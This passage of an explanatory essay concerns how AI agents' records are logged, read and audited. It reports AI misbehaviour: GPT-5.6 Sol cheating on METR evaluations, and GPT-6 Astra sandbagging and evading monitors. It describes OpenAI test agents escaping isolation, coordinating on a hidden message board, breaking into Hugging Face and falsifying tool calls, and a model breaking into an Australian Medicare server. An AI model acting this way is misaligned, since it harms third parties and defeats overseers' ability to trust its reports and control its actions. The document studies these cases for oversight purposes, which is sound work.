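If the editor leaves the old codes in place, anyone who repeats the sums gets 37 where the log has 834. If the editor also replaces the later codes, the log is consistent but ends in 290, and only someone who kept the original final code, 878, can detect the change. The company therefore has to send the latest code regularly to someone who can't edit the log and whom the editor can't influence, such as its outside accountants. If it sends the code every evening, an editor can still rewrite that day's entries before the code is sent.

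The toy rule would be useless in practice, because a false quote of 2,997 also leaves 834. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have about 10⁷⁷ possible codes and no known shortcut for finding a match.

A chain whose last code matches the accountants' copy shows that nobody has changed, removed or inserted an entry since they received it. It also shows that every entry existed by then, so nobody wrote the agent's explanation after prices had moved. But the chain does not show that the entries were true. If the agent had logged B's quote as 2,200, the chain would have preserved the false figure. It also does not show that the log was complete. If C had offered €1,900 and the log had omitted the offer, the codes would still be consistent.

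The same limit applies to more elaborate ledgers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses using a blockchain, a ledger of this kind shared by many parties, to record every task an AI agent completes so that future customers can check the agent's history. The paper points out that an agent could still improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Every entry would be true and unaltered, but a customer with a difficult task would get the wrong impression of the agent.

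### Why results alone mislead

A company that tries to avoid all this by judging the agent only on its results can go badly wrong, as the research organisation METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting faults in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model obtained hidden material that set out the expected answer.

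| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the range its tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The result depends heavily on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. If the evaluators drop the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50 percent, but it rests on only six tasks. METR likewise lost all its data for several informative long tasks when it excluded cheating attempts.

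None of these methods is clearly right for measuring ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. But any cheating that METR did not detect counted as success, which would make even 11.3 hours too high.

An evaluator who saw only which tasks the model passed would have arrived at the highest figure and had no reason to doubt it. A buying agent's low average price is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have bargained well, bought thinner castings or ignored the cost of delivery. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring outcomes from monitoring the process, and consider process monitoring essential when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. Process monitoring takes more work, because someone has to collect and read the intermediate steps.

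### What a reasoning trace is worth

The reasoning trace seems to record the thoughts behind a decision as it was made, which the company could never get from its human buyer. A sentence such as "A's page tells me to ignore other offers, so I will order from A" would be strong evidence, because a model gains little by inventing a damaging reason. A trace that mentions only delivery times and prices is much weaker evidence that nothing else affected the choice. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the thoughts a model writes down don't always match its internal state.

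Researchers call a model monitorable if others can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes in its trace that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this intention out.

Researchers can study how far to trust a trace by measuring whether models can control what they write in it. A model that can't keep a given word out of its trace will probably also struggle to keep a bad intention out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented such a study as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the test, which has more than 14,000 tasks. In one, a model has to answer a question about genetics without using the word "chromosome" in its trace.

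Across more than 13 models, the share of traces that followed such instructions ranged from 0.1 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most models stayed below 10 percent. The same models followed similar instructions for their final answers in 38 to 69 percent of cases. When asked to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it several times, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then used it four more times.

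Six months later, however, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, followed instructions about its trace in 60.9 percent of cases, according to Financial Express, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They aren't directly comparable with every figure from March, because models can control short traces more easily than long ones. But the rise from one OpenAI model to the next is too large to dismiss.

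OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. When testers pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. When testers told Astra that its trace was being watched, it sometimes wrote much less. Financial Express adds that some successful simulated attacks left only tool calls and no trace text.

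OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's more detailed account, which separates these adversarial tests from others in which the testers did nothing to change what the monitors could see.

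In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, OpenAI counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags is the number of misdeeds multiplied by the share that the monitor detects, so the drop could mean that Astra behaves better, as OpenAI infers, or that the monitor misses more. For example, if the monitor detected 80 percent of Sol's misdeeds, then misbehaviour halved if it also detected 80 percent of Astra's, but did not change if it detected only 40 percent. The second case is probably too pessimistic, because a monitor that also reads tool calls depends less on informative traces. Still, METR had warned in June that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

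More recent work suggests that the decline will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. It examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training also reasoned better without a trace, as did models with certain changes to their internal design. Control over the trace could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards high-scoring behaviour, and with training on text written by other models.

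The March study found that one kind of reinforcement learning reduced this control more than tenfold, so the effect probably depends on how the developer trains the model. Pachocki and his colleagues also call their two measures imperfect. Inc. Russia, reporting on their study, notes that being able to change a trace doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

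Cost may also discourage developers from providing informative traces. Inc. Russia mentions earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long trace sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing. A developer that serves millions of requests therefore saves money by choosing the model that is harder to monitor, while its customers bear part of the risk.

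Competition between developers could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly and can do more of the work without writing text. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own traces than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

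### Why developers keep traces away from graders

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader, often another AI model, scores each attempt at a task. OpenAI's policy is not to let graders score the reasoning trace, even if it contains a plan to cheat.

Suppose an honest attempt scores 0.6 on average, a successful cheat scores 1, and the grade depends only on the result. Training then makes cheating more common, but the cheating may still be visible in the trace, so the developer can find it and repair the task. Now suppose the grader also checks the trace and gives zero to any attempt where cheating is visible. An honest attempt still scores 0.6 on average, but a successful cheat that isn't visible in the trace still scores 1. Training now favours hidden cheating, and the developer loses the evidence of the problem.

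The trace then becomes less useful, like the memos the human buyer worded to avoid blame, even if the model isn't trying to do so.

METR credited OpenAI with not training against traces, since this reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. In 2026 OpenAI reported that it had accidentally broken this policy by exposing traces to graders in some training runs for recent models. It found no clear damage to monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, reviewed the evidence and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

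A trace may become less informative even if graders never see it, because training on results alone may favour models that write less. Astra's traces became less informative even though OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research. This loss also affects decisions about training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and Pachocki and his colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of that documentation.

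### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish from records what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) describes what they found and how far they trust their findings.

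The researchers had two main sources. One was a copy of the storage area that the agents had used as an unauthorised message board. It contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, many of them fragments of larger files, which the researchers reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and the full reasoning trace of one agent. Most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens.

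The researchers needed both sources because the board showed what the agents wrote to each other but not why, and each transcript showed only one agent's part. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and established that about 1,200 agents had taken part on the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. The traces suggested that the agents joined mainly to find out how the test scored them, not to steal answers. They also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

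The choice of transcripts also affected what the researchers could conclude. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show how the attackers behaved, but not what share of agents joined the attack, because such a search mostly finds intruders. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by whether the agent had used the message board. With these, the researchers found that of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined.

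To test whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The transcripts also fit one outside source, Hugging Face's report that it had cut off access on 13 July.

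Several doubts remained.

- Some messages went through other channels, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.
- At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained tool-call entries that the agents had falsified. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not exclude it.
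- The researchers could not run experiments on the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

A hash chain would have helped with only one of these doubts. If someone outside the system had received the latest code every hour, the researchers could have checked whether anyone changed the board's messages later. But the falsified tool calls were already false when they entered the transcripts, so a chain would have preserved them. To find such entries, an investigator needs a record made by a different system, such as the one where the action should have taken effect.

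The agents seemed interested in falsifying their actions but not their reasoning traces, although anyone with the full transcript could read both. The researchers weren't sure why, but one of their guesses is that the models had learned not to worry about graders reading their traces, because OpenAI tries not to train on the traces. If so, keeping traces from graders made this investigation more reliable, though a guess about a single incident is weak evidence.

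The largest doubt comes from the use of an AI model to analyze the records. Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked what they could. The copies produced well over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data for an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but weren't confident they would have detected them.

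The counts are more reliable than the account of motives because a simple program can check the number of messages, and a random sample can test whether an agent took part. A claim about why hundreds of agents joined depends on which passages the analysis selected and how it summarised them. The researchers also answered only questions that OpenAI had agreed to, and these did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the company's safeguards had worked.

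Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm at a point in the records about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that the evidence existed early enough to act on. It is less convincing as a test of the system, because OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened. In a separate incident in September, the system flagged an escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. That incident is better evidence that the system works on new cases.

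### When one agent hires another

The Hugging Face investigators could get nearly all their records from one company, but a buying agent's records may be spread over several. Suppose the pump company's agent hires a freight agent from another firm to bring the castings from the foundry, and the freight agent hires a haulage agent from a third firm. If the castings arrive wet and rusted, the pump company needs to know what each agent asked the next one to do.

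Tomašev and colleagues explain why the company may not be able to follow such a chain. The company has a contract with the freight firm but not with the haulier, and the freight firm may not want to reveal whom it uses. The firms may also keep different kinds of logs, or be unable to share them because they contain other customers' data.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a more practical arrangement, in which each agent monitors the one it hires and passes a signed statement back up the chain. The freight agent would check the haulage agent's work and send the pump company's agent a short, digitally signed report with, for instance, a quality score and the resources used. The company would monitor how well the freight agent does this checking, perhaps by requiring a certificate from an independent body.

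A digital signature proves that someone with the freight firm's secret key signed exactly this text. It prevents the firm from later denying that it made the statement, but it doesn't make the statement true. The statement is still the firm's own report on a supplier that it chose and may be liable for.

Reports of faults can also get lost as they pass up a chain of agents. Suppose each agent detects and passes on 90 percent of the faults that reach it from below. The company then hears of 90 percent of the faults at the bottom of the chain if there is one intermediary, but only 66 percent (0.9⁴) if there are four. Because an honest mistake by any intermediary can keep a fault from reaching the company, the company should be able to inspect some of the original records further down, especially for work it can't undo.

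Tomašev and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs for confidential data. With these mathematical methods, the haulier could show that it had calculated something correctly, such as the highest humidity in the lorry, without revealing the measurements or its other customers' loads. Like a hash chain, such a proof is only as useful as the data put into it. If the sensor was in the driver's cab instead of near the castings, they could rust even though the calculation was correct.

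To join their records, the firms need clocks that agree and a job number that every agent copies into its log. It also helps if each agent stores the hash of the instruction it received. If the pump company later claims it asked for a covered lorry and the freight firm denies it, they can hash the text the company now produces and compare the result with the hash in the freight firm's log. A match shows that the freight firm received that text. If the hashes differ, one side has changed something, and a signature on the original message can show which side.

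Joined records matter most when no agent broke its own instructions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can pass down a long chain when every agent carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule. They want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it. Suppose the pump company writes that it would like the castings by 15 April if that costs nothing extra. Its agent asks the freight agent for delivery by 15 April, and the freight agent books an express lorry for an additional €3,000. The freight agent's log shows a clear deadline, and the haulier's log shows a valid booking. The company has to compare its own message with the one its agent sent on to find out where the condition about cost was dropped.

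## Who keeps, reads and answers for an AI agent's records

The pump company can compare those messages only if it can get them, and the party with the best evidence of a fault often has the most to lose by sharing it. The pump company has its own request, but the firm that supplies the buying agent probably keeps the log of what the agent passed on. If the log shows that the agent dropped the condition about cost because of a fault, the supplier may owe the pump company €3,000.

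Developers and deployers are agents too, because users rely on them to run a system that does what users ask, and the public relies on them to stop it from accessing other people's computers without permission. These firms have legitimate reasons to keep the system's records private, such as protecting trade secrets and other customers' data, but they also have less defensible ones, such as avoiding lawsuits and delayed releases. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

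Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models came out on time. The reporters saw messages about the warning, but the claim that no new safeguards followed comes from the unnamed employees.

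OpenAI publicly discussed one incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents. It promised its own framework, but Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers were sceptical of a voluntary one.

### The Australian Medicare portal

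In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to a company statement reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The model had trouble finding the figures, then discovered a way to run commands on a statistics server belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It searched internal files and source code for the answer. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

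The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages, and from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access |
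| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

The government heard about the access 84 days after it happened. For about 55 of those days, OpenAI had records of the access but apparently hadn't read them. It found them only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier runs. It might have helped if someone had read the log in June, but a more detailed log would not have.

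For the other 29 days, people at OpenAI knew and didn't tell the agency, so more reading would not have shortened this delay. Another 12 days passed before the agency asked a question. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, so a duty to notify should also specify whom to notify.

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to contact. Both explanations may be true, but the agency needed few facts to start closing the hole in its server. OpenAI also had better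 channels, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September.

Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The government was therefore like the buyer's director, who doesn't know whether a file exists. It could not conclude anything from OpenAI's silence because it didn't know there was anything to report.

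The email was also only a report of what OpenAI had found. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* quotes it as saying that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But OpenAI's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or it may have written the email carelessly. Services Australia could not tell which from the email alone. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, the email offered supporting evidence "as available".

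The correction partly supports Kwon's worry about speaking too early, but OpenAI could have avoided most of the problem by saying what it had not yet checked. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now notifies people even when its information is incomplete, and that it had recently told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, though it came while politicians and reporters were watching closely.

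OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. *What Also Happened*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the criteria for the first notices, which cover cases where a model may have bypassed security controls or made a service unavailable, or where its misbehaviour harmed a website. These criteria are sensible, but OpenAI decides which cases meet them. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases, which outsiders also have to take on trust.

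### Duties to keep, show and audit records

The European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the provider and the deployer to monitor it.
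- Article 19 requires the provider, which is the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer for the logs that it controls, and also requires it to monitor how the system works. In the Act, a deployer can be a company that uses the system in its own business.

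These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, they will not cover an agent that buys castings, because that isn't a high-risk use. They probably would not have covered the model in the Medicare case either, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue about whether it applies to a model that trains on the live internet.

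Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By the time of the inquiry's hearing, a firm that deleted its logs after six months would have lost those from the first five months of that period.

Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority access to the logs on reasoned request. Customers have no such general right. Article 86 entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation, but not to the records behind it. The pump company should therefore write access to the logs into its contract with the supplier before it lets the agent place any orders.

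Other rules focus more on who reads the records and who is responsible for them. Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. An annual auditor could have taken longer than OpenAI to notice the Medicare access, but might have noticed that nobody was reading the logs. An auditor who depends on the developer for next year's work has a reason to be lenient, so it matters a lot who chooses and pays the auditor.

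Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires financial firms to keep orderly records that let the regulator check whether they follow its rules. It can also act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A bank that uses an AI agent therefore has a named manager with a reason to ask for the agent's log. The FCA's October 2026 paper describes good practice, which guides firms but does not bind them as a rule would.

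President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law. The accord could still make a difference if the auditors publish their findings, because customers and investors could then react. It also matters whether a company can back out once checking becomes inconvenient, as with the director who is tempted to skip her audits.

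Australia may go further. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC, reports that the government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. The government was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome such a requirement. A developer could sincerely want it, because a firm that voluntarily discloses its incidents looks worse than a competitor that has just as many but doesn't report them.

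### Who pays for an agent's mistake

A firm also has a reason to keep records if it has to pay for what its system does. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip.

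Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a passenger. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it follows ordinary legal principles, and it would be strange if a firm could avoid responsibility for its website by automating it.

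Moffatt won partly because he had kept a screenshot. Whether liability also makes firms keep records depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose 100 customers a year claim that a firm's chatbot promised them €600, and 70 of them are telling the truth. If courts believe the customer whenever the firm has no transcript, the firm pays €60,000 a year without transcripts and €42,000 with them. Keeping transcripts therefore saves the firm money if it costs less than €18,000 a year.

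Now suppose customers have to prove their claims, and only 20 of the truthful ones took screenshots. The firm pays €12,000 if it has no transcripts and €42,000 if it keeps transcripts that a court can order it to produce, so liability gives it a reason to delete its records.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive supports the first arrangement. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to private property and loss of data, so the pump company could not use it to recover an overpayment.

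Some firms pay without a court ruling. Willison (2025) notes that the consultancy Deloitte agreed to partially refund the Australian government for a $440,000 report after admitting that it had used generative AI. The report contained citation errors. Anyone could check the citations against the works they named, so the customer didn't need a log of how the AI had produced them.

The Medicare case is harder because Services Australia had not bought anything from OpenAI and had no contract to enforce. The government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, but The Insider reports that government sources thought this unlikely. If they are right, the law gave OpenAI little financial reason to find or report the breach.

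### The cost of reading

By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. At that rate, agents in an organisation of 1,000 people would do 3,100 days of work every day. If a person could read one day of agent work in 48 minutes, reading everything would occupy 310 people full-time.

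OpenAI's review of past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data. Sada Elbalad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها* relays the company's estimate that, if the data were all English text, one person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 66 million years to read it. OpenAI therefore uses AI models for much of the work, running them on about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

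The pump company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its AI agents complete 10,000 jobs a month, such as requesting a quote or changing a delivery, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 16 full-time employees.

The company could instead check 200 jobs at random, which takes 50 hours. If a person reads a share s of the jobs and m of all the jobs are bad, the chance of missing every bad one is about

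(1 − s)ᵐ.

A random sample of 200 jobs has a 13 percent chance of missing every bad job if there are 100 of them, and an 82 percent chance if there are 10. Someone would have to read about 2,600 jobs, which takes 650 hours, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10. Random samples are good for estimating how common a frequent fault is, but poor for finding a rare and serious one like the Medicare access.

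The company could also have another AI system read everything and pass suspicious jobs to a person. Suppose the system flags 90 percent of the bad jobs and 2 percent of the good ones, and the person always recognises a bad job when they read it.

| Method | Human hours, 100 bad jobs | Bad jobs found | Human hours, 10 bad jobs | Bad jobs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 2,500 | 100 | 2,500 | 10 |
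| People read 200 at random | 50 | 2 on average | 50 | 0.2 on average |
| AI reads everything, people read what it flags | 72 | 90 | 52 | 9 |

Although the AI reviewer looks far better, about 200 of the 209 jobs it flags are false alarms when only 10 jobs are bad. A person who has just dismissed 40 flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the company would then miss more bad jobs.

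### Who monitors the monitor

The table assumes that the company knows how good its AI reviewer is. In practice, the reviewer is a second agent whose work the company can't see, apart from the jobs the reviewer flags. If 90 flagged jobs turn out to be bad, there may have been 100 bad jobs, of which the reviewer caught 90 percent, or 225, of which it caught 40 percent.

Economists have long asked who checks human supervisors. Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, considered two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so each can leave more of the effort to the other. A supervisor can watch them but may be lazy too. Their answer was to let the supervisor keep whatever the team earns after everyone else has been paid, so that careless supervision costs the supervisor money.

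A share of the profits can't motivate an AI reviewer. Another AI system that checks the reviewer has the same limitation, and if the agent and both reviewers run on the same model, they may overlook the same faults. At some point, a person or firm that loses money when the review fails has to check the reviewer.

The company can do this by having a person read 200 of the jobs that the reviewer passed as good. If the reviewer catches 90 percent of 100 bad jobs, the person has a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10 it missed. If it catches only 40 percent of 225 bad jobs, the person has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of the 135 it missed. This check takes 50 hours and distinguishes a good reviewer from a poor one fairly well, especially if the company repeats it every month.

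The company could also add 50 jobs it knows are bad to those the reviewer checks. A reviewer that catches 90 percent would flag about 45 of them, and one that catches 40 percent would flag about 20. This gives a quicker answer, but only about the kinds of fault the company thought to plant. A capable model may also recognise the planted jobs and treat them differently.

The pump company has a good reason to check its reviewer, because it pays for any overpriced castings the reviewer misses. A developer may have no such reason when most of the harm falls on others. Suppose another round of checking costs a developer €10,000 and prevents an average of €50,000 in harm, but only a tenth of that harm would fall on the developer. Checking would save the developer only €5,000, so it doesn't check. It would check if it had to bear more than a fifth of the harm, and liability can raise its share above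 that level.

Alchian and Demsetz's answer also gives the owner a reason to find faults but not to tell anyone else about them. If OpenAI had to bear the whole cost of intrusions like the one in Australia, it would read its logs more carefully, but it might be even more reluctant to send the email. Liability therefore works better with a duty to notify and a heavy penalty for concealment.

### Privacy and how long to keep records

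An AI agent's log contains whatever the agent read. The buying agent's log includes emails from people who work at the foundries, and a personal assistant's log might include its user's tax return. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but the GDPR overrides it where the two conflict.

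Large stores of logs also attract thieves. Frenkel and colleagues report that independent researchers found weaknesses at OpenAI that would have let them see users' conversations with ChatGPT. Logs record the people who give an agent its tasks as well as the agent. An engineer who knows that the purchasing director can read every question he types may stop asking the agent whether a casting he approved last year was a mistake.

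Deleting logs early protects these people but can destroy evidence that someone else needs. In May 2025, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. The order covered many users' conversations that had nothing to do with the case. The requirement to preserve new logs ended that September.

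The pump company can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. It might keep the orders, prices and times for two years, because they contain little personal information and a casting may crack a year after delivery. It could delete the full text of the emails and web pages after six months, unless an audit or a dispute has begun. It should set these periods in advance and apply them automatically, because otherwise someone responsible for a bad order could delete the record of it and claim the deletion was routine.

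Under this arrangement, if a casting cracks after nine months, the company can still prove which foundry the agent chose and what it paid. But it can no longer give the agent the same documents again to find out whether something on the foundry's web page influenced the choice.
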